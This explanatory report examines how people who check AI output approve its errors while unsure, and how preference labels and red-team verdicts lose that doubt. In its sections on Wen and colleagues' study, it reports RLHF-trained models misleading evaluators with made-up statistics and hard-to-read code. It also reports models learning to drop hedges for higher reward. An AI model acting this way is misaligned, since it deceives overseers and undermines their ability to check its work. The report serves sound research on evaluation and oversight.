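Evaluators sometimes approve an AI's mistakes while unsure of their verdict. The frequency is harder to establish because most studies of people who check AI work record their verdicts but not their confidence. In the most informative experiment, people approved wrong computer programs with some doubt but wrong answers about a text with none.

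### Radiologists and machine operators

Long before language models, Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that in about 30% of misses, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine counted as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the look lasted longer, and Kundel and Nodine concluded that the radiologist had noticed something and wrongly dismissed it.

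Those dismissals resemble approval under doubt, though we can't tell from a long look what the radiologist felt. Later work suggests that long looks are still informative. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a 2021 review, readers made 50–80% of their correct decisions to pass over a healthy area within a second, but spent an average of 3.1 seconds on the nodules they looked at and missed. Readers performed 16% better when they got a second look guided by where their eyes had lingered. The mix of errors also depends on the kind of image and how people read it. On CT scans, which consist of many slices, failures to look were twice as common among readers who search each slice in turn as among those who scroll quickly through them (60% against 30%).

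Research on automation found a similar variety of errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) studied people who supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some who followed a wrong diagnosis hadn't fully checked it. Others had called up all the readings that contradicted the aid and still followed it, because they either discounted the readings or looked at them without taking them in. Only those who discounted the readings are likely to have doubted the diagnosis.

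In a more recent experiment, *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people followed an aid's recommended manoeuvre 75% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. So they noticed some of its errors, but the figures don't show whether those who followed a wrong recommendation had doubts.

Professional training doesn't prevent such errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

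People may be harder to mislead if they form their own view first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted each X-ray before seeing the AI's opinion, and a wrong opinion lowered their accuracy by only 5 percentage points (10 among students). The two experiments differ in too many other ways to credit the order alone. But *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* found that an aid helped hurried people only if it gave its advice after they had made their own assessment. Dana, like most evaluators, saw the AI's answers first.

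### An experiment that asked evaluators how sure they were

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to check a model's answers to questions about long texts. Each evaluator saw the text, the question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments models process), and most people would need about 15 minutes to read one, so evaluators had to search for the relevant passage.

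Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering checked programs the model had written to solve difficult problems. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

Evaluators rated the output on a five-step scale: 100% or 75% confident that it was right, unsure, or 75% or 100% confident that it was wrong. Wen and colleagues counted the first two steps as approval. They had also used a trial phase to drop evaluators who were careless or agreed blindly with the model, so those who remained were probably better than average.

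Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues trained separate versions of the model with two different reward models. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of text, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which roughly matched how people checked the programs.

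| | Wrong verdicts, before RLHF | Wrong verdicts, after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model was hardly more accurate after training, but people approved its outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in false approvals doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. In one of the reading conditions, evaluators did worse than chance.

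The evaluators didn't put in less effort after the model's RLHF training. People who checked reading answers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests. Depending on the task, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, though with only ten programmers, the result for programs was barely significant (p = 0.049).

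### Certain about texts, unsure about programs

RLHF mainly increased the number of wrong answers that people approved with 100% confidence on the reading task, and the number of wrong programs they approved with 75% confidence on the programming task. Only the programming result fits the idea that evaluators approve work despite having doubts.

Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities, because their payment scheme discouraged people from choosing "unsure". But the details of that scheme make the contrast more convincing.

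On the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for anything else, regardless of the confidence they reported. An evaluator who had a doubt could therefore report 75% instead of 100% without losing pay.

Programmers had to pay for their doubts. If they said they were 100% confident, they earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. If they said 75%, they earned $4 or $2. For a programmer whose verdict has probability p of being right, the expected payments are

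100% confident: 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

75% confident: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

Claiming certainty pays more whenever p is above 1/6, as it is for any verdict a person thinks is more likely right than wrong. A programmer who was 75% sure could expect $7 for claiming certainty and $3.50 for being honest. Some programmers may not have worked this out, but the payments still encouraged them to claim certainty, so they probably had more doubts about the programs than their ratings show.

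Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. If so, their doubt was general. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and some wrong programs from the trained model passed every test that evaluators wrote. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so people had to rely on those tests. Someone who sees three tests pass but can't follow the code has good reason to be about 75% sure. The payments were also the same for wrongly approving a program as for wrongly rejecting one, so approving a program at 75% confidence was a reasonable choice, not acquiescence.

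Wen and colleagues break down confidence only for wrong programs, so it isn't clear whether the programmers were more confident in correct ones. If a programmer reports 75% confidence in every program, the developer learns that the task is difficult but not which programs to recheck.

On the reading task, RLHF seems to have removed some of the cues that would have made evaluators doubt a wrong answer. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often muddled. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, and the evaluator noticed. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more persuasive. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

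In a further experiment, people's doubts closely followed the quality of the argument. Wen and colleagues trained a model to choose the right answer, with no reward for explaining it well. Its answers improved, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and led people to choose "unsure", often when the answer was correct.

### Which results survive the critique?

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that faults in the training code may explain much of the apparent effect of RLHF. They examined the code because they had hoped to build on the experiment.

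Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut each text to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the text. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. When they repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

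They then fixed these faults for the reading task with the general reward model, and used a newer language model that reasoned before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original had stayed at about 50%. When they put the missing-text faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on both the older model and the missing text.

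Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper never mentions this. Withholding the text from the model also makes the experiment a poor imitation of ordinary training, since a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a text would let the model read it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that RLHF normally makes models more misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, and they say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

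The programming result is more reliable, but it also has problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to check. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the training for this task, or for the reading task with the specialised reward model.

They didn't repeat the human part of the experiment either, and their criticisms don't undermine most of its results. The evaluators had the text in front of them, and the wrong answers they approved really were wrong. People with three minutes approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers and over 40% of the wrong answers from before RLHF. The contrast in confidence also holds. The faults arguably make the reading result more worrying, because the model was often inventing evidence about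 a text it had barely seen, and people who could check the text were still certain.

It's unclear whether people would be as certain about a properly trained model's mistakes. A model that has read the whole text makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones might be subtler or might be ordinary misreadings that an evaluator could trace to a particular sentence.

### Correcting an AI's suggestions

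Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment but recorded only verdicts and time. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had supplied the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person checked ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, four of which were wrong.

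People caught 82% of the errors in which a figure was miscopied, such as when two digits were confused, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about which figures to count, even though the rules were on every screen. People probably approved many of these errors without feeling unsure, because some may not have understood the rules, but this is a guess, since nobody asked them.

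The experiment also tested whether people reject fewer figures when rejecting takes more work. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra work rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. This is consistent with the effort making them more willing to approve figures they mildly doubted.

But they rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference in accuracy disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for other factors. Some may have doubted a correct figure, checked it, and dropped the doubt. Without confidence ratings, it's impossible to tell people who ignored a doubt from people who resolved one.

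Workers who had expressed less favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. They were more accurate partly because four in seven of the AI's figures were wrong. If only one in fifty were wrong, the same readiness to reject could make them less accurate than workers with more favourable views.

Two other changes made little difference. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't improve accuracy, and people whose first three suggestions were all wrong were no better at catching later errors. The second result fits what Jones and colleagues found when people got no feedback.

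Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, and their right and wrong verdicts took equally long. Hesitating over the errors might have slowed them down, but a brief pause could easily go unnoticed in an average of nearly a minute, so the times don't rule out doubt. Still, a company that recorded only how long its annotators took couldn't have used those times here to decide which verdicts to recheck.

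### Rating arguments that contain a fallacy

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) did measure confidence. After a short introduction to logical fallacies, 505 people read 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. One comment, for example, argued that people in Nepal should stick to their traditional fear of snakes because it had long saved lives. Participants rated how logical each comment was and how confident they were in that rating, both on scales from 1 to 5.

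Some participants read that a human had written the comments, some that an AI had, and some that a human and an AI had worked together, with either the human or the AI leading. The rest saw no label. In fact, people had written all the comments with help from an AI.

Comments with a fallacy scored about 3.4 for logic when the label named a human, with or without AI help. They scored between 2.4 and 2.6 when the label named an AI, with or without human help, or when there was no label. The labels made no real difference to sound comments, which averaged 3.8. So people in this experiment were more lenient towards bad arguments they attributed to a human. Evaluators usually know that an AI wrote what they are judging, which may make them stricter about its reasoning than about a person's.

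Confidence hardly depended on whether a comment contained a fallacy, averaging 3.86 for comments with one and 3.90 for comments without. Most of this difference came from people who saw no label, whose averages were 3.82 and 3.93. People who saw any of the labels showed no reliable difference.

People who missed a fallacy may have felt doubt that these averages hide. Participants rated confidence in their own judgment, so those who spotted a fallacy and gave the comment a low score could rightly be very confident, which could offset lower confidence among those who missed it. But with a human label, fallacious comments scored nearly as well as sound ones, so many people must have missed the fallacies, and average confidence still didn't fall reliably. Shaw and Nave's participants were also about as confident when their AI assistant was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right.

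The averages for different fallacies do show some sign of doubt. People rated hasty generalisations, which draw a sweeping conclusion from a few cases, as relatively logical, but they were less confident in those ratings. They gave low marks for logic to slippery-slope arguments, which claim that one step will lead to disaster, and were more confident about them. People seem to have been least sure about a type of fallacy that often fooled them. A developer might learn more by comparing confidence across types of error than by relying on a single rating.

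### Long answers and mixed messages

Evaluators of chatbots usually see longer answers than these comments, and length itself can impress them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academic researchers judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat to 23 prompts over three rounds. They scored answers from 1 to 5 on several questions in the first two rounds and reported errors in the third. They could also explain their judgments, but the forms had no question about how confident they were.

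The evaluators tended to reward depth, length and the number of references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work. One evaluator complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. Another objected that the chatbot had named only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although the prompt had asked for a single problem.

The evaluators also let some errors pass without comment. One prompt asked about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said that the charter doesn't exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported the error. Their task in that round was to find errors, so they probably didn't notice this one, though they may have noticed it and thought it too minor to mention.

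In other cases, evaluators gave an answer a positive score and wrote a negative comment beside it. This is some of the most direct evidence that people approve work they have misgivings about, but Oliveira and colleagues don't count how often it happened, and three evaluators are too few to show how common it is. The positive score may also have been right, because a good answer can have a flaw. The evaluators sometimes confused the criteria too, such as by judging an answer's depth when the form asked about its correctness, so a score and its comment may have been about different things. But when the comment did describe a real error, it was the only record of the evaluator's doubt.

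## What does a preference label keep of the rater's doubt?

The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* could write their doubts beside a score. Dana could only choose A or B, so her label doesn't show that she was 65% sure. A developer who collects many labels may still recover some of this doubt, because unsure raters should disagree more often than sure ones. Whether that works depends on how raters turn their doubt into choices.

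### From choices to rewards

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and ranks items from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. An answer three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four on average.

Rewards can be negative but strengths can't, so the model sets each strength to e raised to the power of the reward. If A has reward a and B has reward b, then

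P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The last expression is the logistic function of a − b, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If p is the probability that A beats B, the gap is

a − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

If we treat a rater's confidence as this probability, 55% confidence in A implies a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Dana's 65% implies a gap of 0.62, and 95% implies ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, but the label is "A" in all three cases.

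This loss doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know which answer is better, because A comes out ahead in every case. But RLHF also uses the size of the gap. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the standard result for a language model trained as far as its reward allows. Training multiplies the odds of A relative to B by e^((a − b)/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ = 1, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds by 1.2 and a gap of 2.94 multiplies them by 19. With λ = 0.1, the smaller gap multiplies the odds by about 7 and the larger by about 6 trillion. Real training stops well short of this, but a developer who mistakes a hesitant choice for a firm one will still push the model much harder than the rater's judgment justifies.

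### A hundred raters who are each 60% sure

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers, and each is 60% sure that A is better. The developer looks for the gap, d, that best fits their choices. If k raters choose A, the usual measure of misfit is

−k ln σ(d) − (100 − k) ln(1 − σ(d))

where σ is the logistic function. The slope of this expression is 100σ(d) − k, so the fit is best when σ(d) = k/100. In other words, the reward model should predict that A wins as often as raters chose it.

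If the raters' choices vary in proportion to their confidence, about 60 of the 100 choose A. The fitted gap is then ln(60/40), or 0.41, which is what 60% confidence implies. Averaging the labels recovers the raters' doubt, even though no single label shows it. The estimate is rough because chance alone could easily move the number choosing A anywhere from 50 to 70, and the gap from 0 to 0.85.

But if each rater picks the answer she thinks is more likely to be better, all 100 choose A. The slope is now 100σ(d) − 100, which is negative for every d, so a bigger gap always fits better. A gap of 5 predicts that A wins 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 10 predicts 99.995%. The gap would grow without limit unless something in the training restrained it. Developers can stop training early or penalise extreme rewards, and the reward model also has to fit many other pairs. These restraints determine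 the final gap, and none of them depends on how sure the raters were.

When both mistakes are equally bad, a conscientious rater sensibly picks the answer that seems more likely to be right, which makes her doubt harder to recover from her labels.

Real raters won't all be exactly 60% sure. Suppose their confidence follows a bell curve with an average of 60%, and each of them picks the likelier answer. The result depends on how much they differ from each other:

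| Standard deviation of confidence | Share who choose A | Fitted gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 69% | 0.81 |
| 10 points | 84% | 1.67 |
| 5 points | 98% | 3.76 |
| 0 points | 100% | No limit |

Average confidence is the same in every row, but the fitted gap is always larger than 0.41, and it grows as the raters become more alike. Under these assumptions, the developer can learn from the labels how much raters differ, which is only loosely related to how unsure each rater is. Raters can also disagree when none of them is unsure. If 60 people are certain that A is better and 40 are certain that B is, perhaps because they want different things from an answer, the fitted gap is again 0.41.

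Developers rarely have 100 labels for one pair, so most of the averaging happens across similar pairs. A habit that raters share, such as choosing the tidier answer when they can't judge the content, will therefore look like a firm preference, even if they were unsure each time.

### Cues that all raters share

Raters become more alike when they respond to the same cue, and answer A looks tidy to everyone. If 100 raters saw Dana's two answers and each felt the same slight doubt about "18 cents", they might all be about 65% sure of A and all choose it. The developer would see a unanimous verdict, just as they would for an easy comparison, so checking for disagreement between raters wouldn't reveal the doubt.

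Adding AI judges might not reveal it either. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Google's guidance that language models used as judges can favour longer answers and give too much weight to grammar and formatting. If an AI judge agrees with Dana, the same neat paragraph may have swayed it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose another shared influence, the state raters are in while they work. This includes mood and attention, but not lasting traits such as background or beliefs. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. In one of their examples, a fifth of the labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, so the overall chance rises by 3 points. For two answers that would otherwise be equally popular, this creates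 a log-odds gap of 0.12.

That bias is small for one pair, but it could matter if it recurs across a class of prompts. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce it, because the new labels have the same bias. The extra labels may not make the estimate much more precise either. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels contain about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

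These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The hypothesis is narrower than the arithmetic, holding that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of this, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot answers. They propose checking whether raters' preferences drift during a session or after exposure to distressing prompts. If preferences stay stable after accounting for topic, model version and guideline changes, the hypothesis becomes less likely.

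The arithmetic is also consistent with a tired rater who stops checking figures and picks the tidier answer. This explanation seems at least as plausible as the proposed effect of strain, but the paper doesn't test it.

### What preference datasets record

When Anthropic collected its early preference data, workers could indicate how strongly they preferred one answer to the other. The public version lists only a chosen and a rejected answer for each comparison, so outside researchers who train on it can't use the strength ratings.

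Meta asked its raters for Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023, to choose an answer and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". It used these ratings in training by subtracting a margin, m, from the gap before measuring the misfit:

−ln σ(a − b − m)

A larger margin requires a larger gap between the two rewards for the same fit. In one version, the margin was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". With a margin of 0, the formula is the same as for an ordinary binary label, so a larger gap still always fits better. An "unsure" label therefore still pushed the rewards apart, though less than a confident one did.

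When OpenAI trained WebGPT, an early model that could search the web, it instead counted a tie as a 50% chance that each answer was the better one, which pulls the gap between their scores towards zero. Chatbot Arena also lets its users declare a tie or say that both answers are bad.

None of these scales quite measures confidence. A rater comparing two correct answers may be certain that A is slightly better. But for Dana, A is clearly better if its figure is right and worse if it's wrong. "Slightly better" would misdescribe her view, and "negligibly better / unsure" would give her the same label as a rater who is certain that the answers are equally good. A developer who wants to find verdicts worth rechecking needs to tell these two raters apart.

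More recent practice is only partly public. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompts, the answers and the rater's choice. They often include timestamps and sometimes identify the rater, but rarely show what else she had been working on, for how long, or whether she'd had a break.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how contractors for OpenAI review real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. A rater can write in the critique that a cost looks low. But if the developer trained a reward model only on the ratings, the training data would leave out that doubt.

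Labels also don't show whether the rater made a judgment. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who has worked for various AI companies says they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst output. Other contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Suppose 90 raters are certain of A and 10 click at random. About 95 of the 100 labels will be for A, which gives a fitted gap of 2.94. A hundred careful raters who were each 95% sure of A, and chose it with 95% probability, would produce the same gap.

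Some companies also remove disagreement after raters have recorded it. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation into the people who rate Google's AI products. One of them said that raters whose scores differed had to hold "consensus meetings", where the more domineering one bullied the other into changing their answers. Casilli, a sociologist interviewed for the article, says that discussion can improve accuracy but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result.

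If two raters disagree about a pair of responses, the best-fitting gap between the responses' scores is zero. If one rater then persuades the other and the developer keeps only the revised labels, the best-fitting gap has no limit. The change may be an improvement if the persuader pointed out an arithmetic error, but if she was merely more forceful, the developer has lost the only sign that the comparison was difficult.

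### When raters may not skip

A rater who can't judge an answer may be able to skip it. The students Koriat and Goldsmith tested used a similar option well, mostly withholding answers they had little confidence in. But in December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had restricted skipping for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose workers evaluate Gemini's answers.

Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that the guidelines had previously told contractors to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. The new guidelines said "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful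 content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters also assess things like style and formatting, which don't require expertise. That is a fair point if Google keeps those ratings separate from judgments of accuracy. If a rater gives one overall verdict, her view of the formatting can decide it.

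Suppose 100 people compare two medical answers. Ten are doctors who can see that B is right. The other 90 can't tell and choose A because it's tidier. If the 90 skip the task, all ten labels are for B. If they have to answer, 90 labels are for A, and the fitted gap is 2.2 in favour of the wrong answer. If somebody uses the notes, the developer could set those 90 labels aside. But a note about the whole subject can't show which claim a rater doubted.

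Raters were still working outside their expertise in September 2025, according to the Guardian investigation. One said he got several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle, and had recently had to check answers about astrophysics and maths. Another had her time limit cut from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Raters with less time to check a response are more likely to have to judge it by appearance.

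In the same month, Google laid off about 200 of these contractors, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, which summarizes Wired's reporting. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system that could rate responses automatically. Google says the ratings help it measure how well its products work and don't directly affect its models. But if the ratings train an automatic rater, judgments people weren't qualified to make could shape many later ratings.

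Hiring specialists would help with some of this. The people who now train AI models include laid-off professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). But an astrophysicist's expertise helps only if she gets the astrophysics questions, and skipping was one way for other raters to redirect them.

### Answers that admit doubt

Preference labels can also teach an AI to leave out its own doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets, including Anthropic's early one, for hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe". Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly less common in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected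 ones (2.95%).

The bias is small. A gap of 0.12 means that annotators chose about 47% of the hedged texts, assuming equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so people may not have made all of the choices.

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open-source reward model trained on these datasets, and found a much larger difference. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means a plain statement should beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time. Training seems to have magnified a slight preference. But the researchers scored only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", so complete answers might show a smaller gap.

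Annotators may have had good reason to mark hedged answers down. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine language models from 2023 multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. A rater who can't check a claim could reasonably treat a hedge as a warning. But during training, a model can earn a higher reward by dropping the hedge without becoming more accurate. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the original models hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite.

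This could make later errors harder to sense. In another of the experiments, people saw the beginning of an AI's reply to a hard question about capital cities and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on about 90% of plain statements, much as they did on emphatic ones, but looked up the answer for about 90% of hedged ones. So people treated a statement as confident unless it contained a hedge.

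### Training on probabilities instead of choices

A developer who knows how sure a rater was can use a soft label, which stores a probability instead of a single choice. If Dana's label says 65% for A, the misfit is

−0.65 ln σ(d) − 0.35 ln(1 − σ(d))

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.65, at a gap of 0.62. A single soft label can therefore set a finite target for the gap, whereas with a binary label a bigger gap always lowers the loss. How useful the soft label is depends on whether raters' stated confidence is accurate.

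Soft labels can also come from several people's votes. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, used votes to train autoraters, AI models that judge other models' answers. These autoraters predicted what share of a population would prefer one answer over another, instead of naming the better answer.

Li and colleagues compared two ways to spend 50,000 votes. One autorater learned from 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, averaged into a soft label. Another learned from 50,000 prompts with a single binary vote each, through reinforcement learning. Its reward for each prediction was

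1 − (p − y)²

where p is the predicted share for an answer, and y is 1 if the vote went to that answer and 0 if it didn't. Suppose 60% of people prefer A. Predicting 60% earns an average reward of 0.76, while predicting 100% earns only 0.60. An autorater can therefore learn the right share without ever seeing more than one vote on a prompt.

The binary votes gave better results. For an autorater built on Google's Gemma 2, the root-mean-square error in the predicted share was about 28 percentage points after training on binary votes, 31 after training on soft labels, and 35 when the same model was simply asked for its confidence. It agreed with the majority on 87%, 83% and 78% of comparisons respectively. The two trained autoraters also differed in their training method and in how many prompts they saw, so this doesn't show that soft labels are worse. With a different reward formula, the advantage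 of binary votes in root-mean-square error nearly disappeared. Still, the result suggests that a developer who has to choose may do better to buy one vote on many prompts than ten votes on a few.

The votes came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. Its settings also added randomness, so its votes could split on a close comparison. This makes it more like raters whose choices vary in proportion to their confidence, which is the case where averaging works. Averaging would recover less doubt from human raters who all pick the more likely answer.

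Li and colleagues tested their autoraters on 1,000 comparisons that three people had each judged. The Gemma autorater trained on binary votes agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But the test didn't measure whether an autorater could predict how people would split.

An autorater that could predict the split would still estimate what people prefer, which isn't always correct. If 98 out of 100 raters chose the answer with the 18-cent figure, a perfectly calibrated autorater would give that answer a 98% chance of being preferred.

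## What happens to doubt in red-team reviews, release decisions and human sign-off?

Unlike Dana, who judged which of two answers was better, a red-team reviewer judges whether an AI misbehaved. Researchers usually summarise red-team verdicts as an attack success rate, the share of attempts to provoke harmful behaviour that worked. To calculate it, they need a yes or no for every attempt, including those the reviewer couldn't decide on.

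### Turning a rating into a success or a failure

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 US crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get AI assistants to say something harmful. After each conversation, the worker rated the attempt from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). The workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful and reported success about 35% of the time.

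Three other people then rated each of 1,000 of these conversations on the same scale. To measure agreement, the researchers used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means raters always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance. Among the original worker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as successes and all others as failures, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker.

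If every rater calls 35% of attempts successful, two raters will agree by chance on 0.35² + 0.65², or 54.5%, of them. A kappa of 0.49 then means that they agree on about 77% of attempts and give opposite verdicts on the other 23%.

Agreement rose partly because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a full disagreement, and merging the two scores removes that disagreement. But merging also puts a 2 in the same category as a 0. A reviewer might give a 2 because the reply was mildly harmful, or because she couldn't tell whether it was harmful. The five-point scale doesn't separate these reasons, but a 2 might at least prompt somebody to take another look, which the label "failure" won't do.

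Raters also lacked the knowledge to judge some attempts. A person who knows no chemistry can't tell whether a chatbot's instructions for making a drug would work. Ganguli and colleagues suggested letting workers flag attempts that needed an expert to judge them, which would have recorded one common reason for doubt.

The models in that research are long out of date, but researchers still reduce harm to a yes or no. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most relied on automatic evaluators, and only 13 used human annotators.

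Wan and colleagues also had eight automatic evaluators judge the same 1,040 responses. One was an AI judge that scored each response from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when the researchers counted scores of 3 and above as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s, as some papers do. The stricter cutoff turned about 34 responses with a 3 or a 4 from successes into failures. Another judge, with a scale from 0 to 10, gave nearly the same rate at every cutoff because most of its scores were at the two ends. The cutoff matters most when evaluators use the middle of the scale, which is where I expect doubtful reviewers to put their ratings.

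The eight evaluators agreed that 918 of the responses were failures and 10 were successes. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses the paper's first author had labelled successes. A reviewer who rechecked only those 112, about a tenth of the total, would therefore have found most of the successes. Disagreement was a useful signal here even though some of it came from mistakes, such as one tool flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs.

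The 48 labels came from one person, though, and Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator's knowledge limits what they can check. Someone who can judge code may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. That annotator may feel no doubt, in which case even a well-designed form wouldn't capture any.

### How far do human reviewers agree now?

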